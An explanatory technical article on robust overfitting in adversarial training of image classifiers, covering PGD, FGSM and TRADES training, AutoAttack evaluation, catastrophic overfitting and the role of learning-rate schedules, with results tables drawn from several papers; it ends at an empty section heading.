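# Robust overfitting in adversarial training: why robust test error rises before training ends

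## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to classify inputs correctly even after an attacker has slightly altered them. The network trains on altered inputs instead of the originals, and researchers judge it by its robust test error, the share of unseen inputs it misclassifies under attack. Most image experiments show robust overfitting, in which this error reaches a minimum partway through training and then rises while the error on attacked training inputs keeps falling.

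The best-known example of robust overfitting is in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020). They trained a network for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's weights, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to a low of 43.2% soon after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

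### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though a person can hardly tell it from an ordinary one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an early demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph by adding a pattern too faint to see. Nobody has a formula for what a person can hardly notice, so researchers instead allow the attacker any change whose size, in a stated norm, is at most ε, the perturbation radius.

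The ℓ∞ norm of a change to an image is the largest amount by which any single colour value moves. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 before giving the values to a network. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, therefore lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. With an ℓ2 radius of 128/255, which Rice and colleagues also used, an attacker could move one value by 128 levels or all of them by about 2.3 levels each.

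An ℓ∞ attack that moves every value by the full eight levels has an ℓ2 length of roughly 443/255, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, so error rates under the two norms are not comparable. Under either norm, the result must still be a valid image, so attack programs clip any value outside the range 0 to 255, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

### The min-max objective

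Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form. For training inputs x with labels y, it is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, f for the network and δ for the change to each input. The loss ℓ grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label.

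The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and looks for the permitted change to the input that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked inputs. In practice, the program alternates between the two. It attacks a small batch of images using the current weights, updates the weights once on the attacked versions, then discards those versions and moves to the next batch. It has to attack each image again in the next epoch because the weights have changed.

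Mądry and colleagues stated the objective as an average over the population of possible inputs. If that average were close to zero, almost no permitted attack would succeed on any input the network is likely to receive. However, training can only work on the finite sum above, and that sum can fall while the population average stays high or even rises, as happens in robust overfitting.

### PGD, FGSM and TRADES

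For a deep network the inner maximum has no exact solution that anyone can compute in reasonable time. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps uphill on the loss and pulls the change back whenever it leaves the permitted region. For the ℓ∞ norm one step is

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \delta^{(t)}),\, y\big)\Big)$$

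where α is the step size. Rice and colleagues used a radius of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255 from a random starting point. Take a single pixel value whose random start happens to be +3/255, and suppose that the gradient at this pixel is positive throughout, meaning that a brighter pixel always raises the loss. The first step takes the change to 5/255 and the second to 7/255. The third would take it to 9/255, which is over the limit, so the clip sets it to 8/255. There it stays for the other seven steps. Had the gradient turned negative at the fourth step, the change would have dropped to 6/255.

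The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so a pixel with little influence on the loss moves as far as one with a large influence. The ℓ∞ norm limits each value separately, so moving one does not reduce how far the others can move. The attack takes many steps because all 3,072 values move at once, and the gradient at one pixel can change as the rest of the image changes. Ten steps of two levels are also enough to cross the whole permitted interval, which is sixteen levels wide.

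The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, takes a single step of full size. Starting from the unaltered picture, the pixel in the example would jump from 0 to 8/255 at once. This is the best possible change if the loss is linear across the permitted region. If the loss curves, the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the region. FGSM is attractive because it needs only one gradient computation, compared with ten for ten-step PGD.

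TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, keeps the small steps of PGD and changes the objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \Big[\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, and the second penalizes predictions that change under attack. The attack inside TRADES therefore searches for the change to the image that moves the prediction furthest from the network's prediction on the clean image, without using the true label. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image because at the image itself the two predictions agree and the gradient is zero. The weight 1/λ controls the tradeoff between accuracy under attack and accuracy on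 clean images. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

### Two error rates and two gaps

Standard error is the share of unaltered inputs that a network misclassifies. Robust error is the share it misclassifies when an attacker may alter each input within the perturbation radius, and robust accuracy is 100% minus robust error. Robust error can never be lower than standard error, because the attacker may leave an input unchanged. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two the boundary error. It is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that an attacker can alter, within the radius, to cause a misclassification. Their main CIFAR-10 network had a standard test error of 15.1% and a robust test error of 43.4% under 20 steps of PGD, so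 the boundary error was about 28 percentage points.

Researchers can compute robust error on both the training and test images at every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). These measurements give two gaps. The best–final gap is the final robust test error minus the lowest robust test error of any checkpoint. The train–test gap is robust test error minus robust training error at the same checkpoint.

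Robust overfitting requires robust test error to rise while robust training error keeps falling, so neither the train–test gap nor the best–final gap is enough on its own to identify it. Suppose robust test error falls to 50% at epoch 100 and stays there until epoch 200, while robust training error keeps falling to 20%. The train–test gap at the end is 30 points, but the best–final gap is zero because the last 100 epochs did not harm test performance. Now suppose robust test error falls to 45% and then rises to 55%, and robust training error also rises to 55%, perhaps because the learning rate is too high. The best–final gap is 10 points and the train–test gap is zero, but this is not overfitting because training error rose too.

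The gap between best and final robust test error is biased slightly upward. Rice and colleagues defined "best" as the lowest error at any single checkpoint and "final" as the mean over the last five epochs, so a curve that only fluctuated around a constant level would still show a positive gap. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation over the last five epochs was only 0.4 points. Fluctuations of that size could explain a gap of half a point but are unlikely to explain the observed gap of 8.2 points.

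### Why PGD understates robust error

An input counts towards robust error if any permitted change to it leads to a wrong answer. PGD tries only a few of these changes. If one of them causes a wrong answer, the input definitely counts, but if none does, an untried change still might. The error rate that PGD reports is therefore a lower bound on the true robust error.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the bound was tight. For individual test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers, though they conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, then showed that PGD can miss many adversarial examples, partly because of its fixed step size and partly because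 it usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In one published CIFAR-10 network, almost every gradient entry was rounded to zero. When Croce and Hein divided the network's raw output scores by a constant, which does not change its classifications, PGD found adversarial examples that it had missed before.

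Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's scores are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten percentage points.

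For well-behaved adversarial training, the correction is smaller but not negligible. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 raised the main TRADES network's measured robust error from 43.4% to 43.6%, whereas AutoAttack put it at 46.9%. Using varied attacks evidently reveals more errors than running one attack for more steps. The robust error of a network from Rice and colleagues rose from a reported 42% to 46.6%.

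AutoAttack gives only a lower bound on robust error, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimal test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists each network's AutoAttack result next to the best known accuracy. Underestimating the error has a fairly mild effect on the CIFAR-10 curve. If PGD misses about four points at every checkpoint, the whole curve is about four points too low, but the gap between the best and final checkpoints does not change. The measured gap would be wrong only if the shortfall changed during training, which is a good reason to run AutoAttack on both checkpoints.

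### Why the rise was unexpected

Classical statistics would have predicted a rise in test error, on the grounds that a model flexible enough to reach zero training error has fitted accidents of its training data and will do badly on new data. By 2020, few people who trained large networks worked on that assumption. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) had shown that standard image networks can reach zero training error even on randomly assigned labels, yet the same kinds of network classified new images well when fitted just as closely to the true labels. In ordinary training, the test loss generally kept falling with the training loss, so practitioners trained for as long as they could. Many saved the best checkpoint, but Rice and colleagues remark that in ordinary training it tends to come at the end anyway.

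The theoretical support for this habit was double descent, a term from *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018). In double descent, test error first falls as a model grows, then rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again, often below the earlier minimum.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that test error could fall, rise and fall again as they trained a network of fixed size for longer. The effect was strongest when some of the training labels were wrong. They also saw this pattern in adversarial training as model size increased. They were more cautious about long training than was common, writing that the effect of training time was still "up for debate" and that it was better to stop early for networks only just large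 enough to fit their data. But their results suggested that further training could undo overfitting in larger networks, so someone who saw robust test error start to rise at epoch 100 had a reasonable basis for continuing to train.

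## How large the gap is, and in which kinds of training it appears

Rice and colleagues ran PGD adversarial training on four image datasets, with an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 attack on each. In all eight cases, robust test error was higher at the end of training than at the best earlier checkpoint, by between 1.2 and 31.8 percentage points.

Robust overfitting also occurred in larger networks. In CIFAR-10 experiments with Wide ResNets (convolutional networks with extra channels in each layer) of different widths, the widest network's robust test error rose seven points, from 41.8% at its best checkpoint to 48.8% at the end of training. The extra width did help, since a network half as wide ended with an error of 51.4%.

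### Eight measurements

Besides CIFAR-10, the datasets were SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much bigger set of larger photographs). Rice and colleagues used a Wide ResNet ten times the basic width for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ attack, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and a smaller ResNet-18 for the other experiments. On the three smaller datasets they used the 200-epoch schedule described above for CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 images and tenfold cuts in the learning rate. The ℓ2 attack took ten steps of 15/255. Figures in the table are percentages of test images, except the gap, which is in percentage points. "Final" is the mean of the last five epochs.

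| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best robust error | Final robust error | Gap | Standard error at best checkpoint | Final standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
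| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, radius unclear | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

On the three smaller datasets, the gap is larger with the ℓ∞ attack than with the ℓ2 attack. This may be mostly because the ℓ2 attack is weaker at these radii, rather than because of the norm itself. On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoint misclassifies 28.4% of images under the ℓ2 attack and 43.2% under the ℓ∞ attack.

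The damage on CIFAR-100 is also greater than the drop in percentage points suggests. The ℓ∞ network classified only 28.1% of attacked images correctly at its best and 21.4% at the end of training, so it lost almost a quarter of its robust accuracy, compared with about a seventh for the CIFAR-10 network.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust test error began to rise after the first cut in the learning rate. On SVHN it began to rise before the first cut, after only nine epochs with the ℓ2 attack. Rice and colleagues attribute the earlier rise to the lower initial learning rate they used on SVHN.

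Other groups have found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) describes a large drop in robust accuracy after the first learning-rate cut in both a ResNet-18 and a 34-layer Wide ResNet. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and measured a robust error of 52.2% at the best checkpoint and 57.5% at the last, a gap of 5.3 points.

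### What happens on unaltered images

Standard error fell slightly between the best and final checkpoints in five of the eight experiments. The best checkpoint is the one with the lowest robust error, so its standard error can be higher than the final checkpoint's. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ attack, standard error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% while robust error rose by 8.2 points. The boundary error, which is robust error minus standard error, therefore grew from 29.3% to 38.0%, meaning that the attack turned more correct predictions into wrong ones. Someone monitoring only standard test error would have seen a slow improvement and kept training.

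There are three exceptions. On CIFAR-100 with the ℓ2 attack, standard error rose by 2.4 points, less than half the rise in robust error. On ImageNet, standard error rose by 13.5 points with the ℓ∞ attack and 23.1 points with the ℓ2 attack, so those networks got much worse at the task overall.

### How far to trust the numbers

Rice and colleagues checked how much of the gap comes from using the test set to pick the best checkpoint. They held back 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and used those to choose a ResNet-18 checkpoint instead. That checkpoint had a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set. Choosing on the test set therefore lowered the reported error by about 0.2 points in this run, which is small compared with the gap of 8.2 points.

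Sampling error is a separate matter. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and for an error rate p measured on n images the standard deviation from sampling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.432 \times 0.568}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.5 \text{ percentage points.}$$

If the best and final checkpoints had faced different sets of images, the uncertainties would combine to about 0.7 points for the gap. However, they faced the same images, so an image that is hard for both adds nothing to the uncertainty. Only the images whose outcome changed matter. If b images went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard deviation is roughly

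$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

A gap of 8.2 points means that 820 more images went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If no image went from wrong to right, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.27 points. If 500 did, then 1,320 went from right to wrong, and the standard deviation is 0.42 points. Even with the pessimistic standard deviation of 0.7 points, the gap is more than eleven times its sampling error.

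The smallest gap in the table, 1.2 points on SVHN with the ℓ2 attack, is less certain than the others. Robust error in that run had a standard deviation of 0.27 points over the last five epochs. If it fluctuated by that much around a constant level for 200 epochs, its lowest point would typically be about 0.7 points below the average. This calculation overstates the effect of noise, because most of the 200 checkpoints were nowhere near the minimum, but a gap of one point on its own would still be weak evidence of robust overfitting.

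These fluctuations come from successive epochs of the same training run, so they don't show how much the gap would change if someone retrained the network from a different random start. Results from other groups offer some reassurance, although the sizes of the gaps are hard to compare because the networks and attacks differ.

### The ImageNet results

The two largest gaps in the table are also the hardest to interpret. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues took robust networks that another group had released and continued training them at a low learning rate, rather than training from scratch. They had logs of the earlier training for the ℓ2 network but not for the ℓ∞ network, and they did not know how long the other group had trained the latter.

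The ℓ∞ network's final robust error was 85.5%, with a standard deviation of 8.87 points over the last five epochs, far higher than on any other dataset. Noise this large makes the checkpoint with the lowest error a poor reference point. If the error had fluctuated this much around a constant level for 100 epochs, the minimum would typically have been about 22 points below the mean, which is nearly the whole measured gap.

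A better baseline is the released network's robust error before any further training, 66.4%, because nobody chose that checkpoint for its low error in this experiment. The final mean is still 19 points higher, so the network clearly deteriorated, but the figure of 22.8 points is much less precise than it looks.

The final error of the ℓ2 network varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.16 points, so noise cannot explain much of its 31.8-point gap. However, Rice and colleagues report the radius inconsistently, as 76/255 in their tables, 128/255 in the text and 3 in their description of the attack. A radius of 3 is about ten times the figure in the tables, but it is the only one that suits the attack they describe, which took seven steps of length 0.5. A single step of that length would overshoot a radius of 76/255 (about 0.3) and would almost exactly reach the edge of a radius of 128/255.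 The gap is probably a result for radius 3, so a direct comparison with the ℓ2 gaps on the smaller datasets would be unreliable.

### Standard training, FGSM and TRADES

Rice and colleagues contrast robust overfitting with the steady fall of test loss in standard training. But their table reports error, and loss can rise while error stays the same. Suppose a network misclassifies an image and gives the correct class a probability of 0.3. If further training lowers that probability to 0.01, the cross-entropy loss on the image rises from 1.2 to 4.6, but the image still counts as one error. A rise in test loss during standard training would therefore be comparable to robust overfitting only if test error also rose.

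Measured by test error, overfitting in standard and adversarial training differs in degree. Standard training can also overfit, as the double-descent experiments had shown, and *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Han and Yu, 2023) treats this as a problem that needs its own remedy. But on an ordinary benchmark with correct labels, practitioners do not expect to lose eight points by training to the end. Wei and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 training without any attack and found that the features behind the network's decisions hardly changed between epochs 150 and 200, whereas in adversarial training they changed a great deal after the best checkpoint.

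Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting when they trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM instead of PGD, still using PGD to measure robust error. With an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, robust error rose from 53.7% to 59.8%, a gap of 6.1 points. With the ℓ2 attack, it rose from 29.2% to 31.6%. Standard error fell in both cases.

Robust overfitting also occurs with TRADES. Under the ℓ∞ attack, its robust error rose from 45.0% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end of training, a gap of 5.6 points, while standard error fell from 15.9% to 15.0%. Elsewhere in the paper, Rice and colleagues report 44.1% for the best checkpoint, which would make the gap 6.5 points. They used two slightly different versions of PGD for evaluation, which may explain the difference. TRADES differs from PGD adversarial training in both its attack and its objective, but neither difference prevented the rise in robust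 error.

Whether a TRADES experiment shows robust overfitting depends on how long it runs. Rice and colleagues tried two networks, each with two training schedules, and saw a clear rise in robust test error in three of the four combinations. The exception was a ResNet-18 on the original TRADES schedule, which lasts 100 epochs and first cuts the learning rate at epoch 75. The published TRADES code stops at epoch 76, so anyone who ran it as supplied would have stopped close to the best checkpoint and would not have seen robust overfitting.

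The TRADES run with the ℓ2 attack deserves less weight. Its robust error rose from 53.6% to 58.2%, but even the lower figure is almost twice the 28.4% that PGD adversarial training achieved against an attack of the same radius. Its standard error more than doubled, from 15.7% to 33.9%. TRADES had no recommended settings for ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10, so Rice and colleagues used the attack settings that had worked for PGD, which may have suited TRADES badly.

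### The effect of the perturbation radius

Wei and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ radii of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. At 2/255, robust test accuracy declined only mildly after its peak, and the decline became more severe as the radius grew. One would expect the gap to shrink with the radius, because standard training is the same as adversarial training with a radius of zero.

Above 8/255 the trend in percentage points reverses. Wei and colleagues report these robust accuracies:

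| Training radius | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy | Drop in points | Drop as share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

They take the smaller drops as a sign that very strong attacks reduce robust overfitting, and attribute this to features that the network never learns. The last column, calculated from their figures, suggests a simpler explanation, that a network trained at 16/255 has less robust accuracy to lose and loses about the same fraction of it. The evidence that the effect grows up to 8/255 is fairly good, but beyond that it appears to shrink only when the drop is measured in percentage points, not as a fraction of robust accuracy.

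### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can also fail much more abruptly. In catastrophic overfitting, the network loses nearly all its robustness to PGD, often within a single epoch, but still resists the one-step attack it was trained on. Rice and colleagues saw this when they used FGSM with a step size of 10/255, which earlier work had recommended. When they reduced the step size to 7/255, they saw the gradual rise from 53.7% to 59.8% without the collapse, so that rise was not a mild case of catastrophic overfitting.

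Running PGD on the training images distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. After catastrophic overfitting, the network has learned to resist one particular attack and is no more robust to other attacks on its training images than on new ones, so PGD on a single training batch will expose the failure. In robust overfitting, the network does resist PGD on its training images, and its resistance improves with every epoch. A stronger attack on those images causes no sudden collapse, because the weakness appears only on images the network has not trained on.

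Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured the collapse during FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the fall took only 75 batches. In a run with checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11% between consecutive checkpoints, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Detecting the collapse requires a strong enough test attack, since measured accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse.

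Pan's explanation is that the training loss barely changes as the network loses robustness, so training has almost no gradient to correct the drift in the weights. Pan kept a running average of the network's recent weights, and this averaged network stayed robust throughout the collapse. When Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%.

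Pan proposes resetting the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops sharply. Pan tested this on a modified one-step method that collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it. The reset fails in plain FGSM training because the running average eventually drifts along with the weights.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) look at the inputs instead of the weights. They tested a network that had collapsed after FGSM training at 8/255 by attacking it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy was high for steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to classify inputs correctly at about the fixed distance used in training, but still made errors between the original input and that distance. They call this epsilon overfitting, and their method, SORA, counters it by varying the step size during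 training. This consistently prevented the collapse in their experiments.

Comparing two gradients during one-step training can also give early warning of the collapse, with almost no extra computation. The training already computes the gradient of the loss at the starting point of the attack, and needs only a small extension to compute it at the attacked image. When the loss is close to linear between these points, the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. In one FGSM run, their agreement began to fall at batch 3775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Pan found a comparable signal, a growing disagreement between the directions of the one-step and PGD attacks, which started 200–300 batches before the collapse. Someone who checks the network only once per epoch can easily miss both signals.

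The different symptoms may still have a common cause. Lin and colleagues argue that in standard, robust and catastrophic overfitting, the network becomes excessively confident on particular training examples, a behaviour they call over-memorization. They report that removing or altering the examples on which the network is most confident reduces all three. This suggests a common cause, but limiting how closely a network fits its training data could plausibly help against several unrelated faults. The distinction still matters in practice, because preventing the collapse in FGSM training did not prevent the slower rise in test error.

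### Vision transformers and language models

Almost all the measurements so far come from convolutional image classifiers. There is little evidence on the best–final gap in vision transformers, a now-common alternative that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports results for two large transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, adversarially trained on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255. With the basic training method, they reached 28.8% and 37.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper gives only one result for each network, and training lasted only ten epochs to save time, so these figures don't show whether longer training would have made the networks less robust.

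Wei and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 and compared its best and last checkpoints. The features behind its decisions changed between the two in the same way as in their convolutional networks. This makes it likely that transformers also undergo robust overfitting, but the change in features doesn't measure how much robust error rises.

In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) found that robust test loss rises with the number of epochs when they adversarially train pre-trained language models. They attribute the rise to memorization of the attacked training examples. This extends the phenomenon beyond images, but loss can rise without new errors if a model becomes more confident in its existing mistakes. The loss curve therefore doesn't show how many more texts the model misclassifies at the end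 of training than at its best.

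## Experiments that change the training recipe

Rice and colleagues changed one part of training at a time to find out what prevents the rise in robust test error. Most of these experiments used CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and a pre-activation ResNet-18, which normalizes the input to each convolution instead of its output. This network is smaller than the Wide ResNet that reached 43.2%, and its lowest robust test error with the usual recipe was 46.7%. Without extra data, none of the schedules, penalties or image alterations they tried did clearly better than keeping the checkpoint with that error.

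### Learning-rate schedules

Robust test error on CIFAR-10 starts to rise soon after the first cut in the learning rate, so the abrupt cut is an obvious possible cause. Rice and colleagues compared the usual piecewise schedule with four smoother ones.

| Schedule | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | 200 | 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 100 and 0.001 from epoch 150 |
| Multiple-step | 500 | Starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.01 every 50 epochs, down to 0.01 |
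| Linear | 200 | 0.1 until epoch 100, then a steady fall to 0.01 at epoch 150 |
| Cosine | 200 | Falls from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve |
| Cyclic | 200 | Rises steadily from 0 to 0.2 at epoch 80, then falls steadily to 0 |

The smoother schedules gave smoother error curves, but robust overfitting still occurred. With the multiple-step, linear and cosine schedules, error reached its minimum well before the end of training. The cyclic schedule reached its minimum near the end, but stretching it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoint worse. The best checkpoint from each of these four schedules was worse than the best from the piecewise schedule. One likely reason is that an abrupt cut in the learning rate brings its benefit within an epoch or so, before much overfitting has built up, whereas with a gradual reduction, overfitting builds up while the benefit is still arriving.

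Rice and colleagues also tuned the piecewise schedule. Making the first learning rate cut at epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 instead of 100 gave best errors between 46.9% and 47.4%, no better than the original 46.7%. The rate after the cut mattered more, with best errors of 49.3% at 0.05, 47.8% at 0.03 and 46.0% at 0.006. The 46.0% result is weak evidence of an improvement because it is only 0.7 points below the original and they chose it on the test set. Robust overfitting occurred in all of these runs.

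The finding that smooth schedules worsen the best checkpoint may not hold for every recipe. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested cosine and linear schedules on a ResNet-18 while keeping a running average of its weights. The averaged network's best accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.6% with the cosine schedule and 50.7% with the linear one, compared with 49.9% with the piecewise schedule. Accuracy then fell just as much with all three, to between 43.8% and 44.6%.

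### Whether the cut causes the rise

Wang and colleagues argue that reducing the learning rate triggers robust overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 epochs at a constant rate of 0.1, and its robust test accuracy stayed roughly level. When they cut the rate, accuracy began to fall soon afterwards, whichever epoch they chose for the cut. They also tried dividing the rate by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20, and larger cuts led to larger falls in accuracy.

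A related set of runs shows how strong this effect is. The figures are AutoAttack accuracies for networks with averaged weights, in percent.

| Rate divided by | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 50.80 | 50.75 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 50.81 | 50.58 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 50.38 | 46.95 | 3.43 |
| 10 | 49.89 | 43.83 | 6.06 |

With the smallest cuts to the learning rate, the drop in robust accuracy almost disappears and the best checkpoint is slightly better. Rice and colleagues, by contrast, found that deeper cuts improved the best checkpoint. Weight averaging probably explains the difference. A high learning rate makes the weights fluctuate between updates. Lowering the rate and averaging the weights over many updates both reduce this noise, so a network with averaged weights has less to gain from a deep cut.

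However, robust test error can also rise without any cut in the learning rate. It did so on SVHN, where Rice and colleagues started at a rate of 0.01. SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in other ways, but Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, found that robust test accuracy also declined after its peak on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN when they trained networks at a fixed rate of 0.01. It declined faster at larger perturbation radii.

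These results are consistent if overfitting depends on how low the learning rate is, rather than on the act of cutting it. A constant rate of 0.1 is too high for the network to fit its attacked training images closely, whereas a rate of 0.01 is low enough from the start. Rice and colleagues explain the early rise on SVHN in much the same way. Wang and colleagues also point to the low rate, which they argue lets the network fit finer local detail. They found that cosine and linear schedules cause overfitting too, since the rate eventually becomes small.

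A simple case shows how the rate can limit the fit. Suppose that the loss along one direction in the space of weights is (a/2)w², where a is the curvature and the minimum is at w = 0. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta a w = (1 - \eta a)\,w$$

The weight approaches the minimum only if ηa, the learning rate times the curvature, is less than 2. At a rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle only in directions with a curvature below 20, and at 0.01 the limit rises to 200. If fitting the peculiarities of individual training images requires settling in sharply curved directions, a network can fit them only after the rate has fallen. Real training uses momentum and small random batches, which change these limits, but a lower rate still lets the weights settle in more sharply curved directions.

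The learning rate threshold probably varies between datasets. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, the ℓ2 ImageNet network changed little during continued training at 0.01 and deteriorated only after they cut the rate to 0.001. The ℓ∞ network, which was already at 0.001, deteriorated gradually with no further cut. A cut is the usual way to reach a harmful rate, but it is not necessary for robust overfitting. The experiments at 0.1 don't rule out a rise in robust test error after more than 1,000 epochs.

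### Schedules that end before the rise

A training schedule can avoid the rise in robust test error by ending before it starts. Rice and colleagues trained a network with FGSM for 50 epochs on a cyclic learning rate schedule that peaked at 0.2. Its final robust error was 53.2%, slightly better than the 53.7% at the best checkpoint of their 200-epoch FGSM run. They had to choose the number of epochs carefully, because too few left the network undertrained and too many led to robust overfitting again. Xiao and colleagues interpret the cyclic schedule as a form of early stopping, because it usually needs fewer training steps.

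*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) describes a schedule that achieves the same result differently. It halves the learning rate at every epoch after the 75th, so ten epochs later the rate is about a thousandth of its earlier value. The remaining epochs together add up to at most one epoch at the original rate (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on), whereas the 50 epochs at 0.01 in the piecewise schedule add up to five epochs at 0.1. The network passes quickly through the harmful range of learning rates and then almost stops changing. The paper calls this an early-stopped version of the TRADES baseline.

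### Network width

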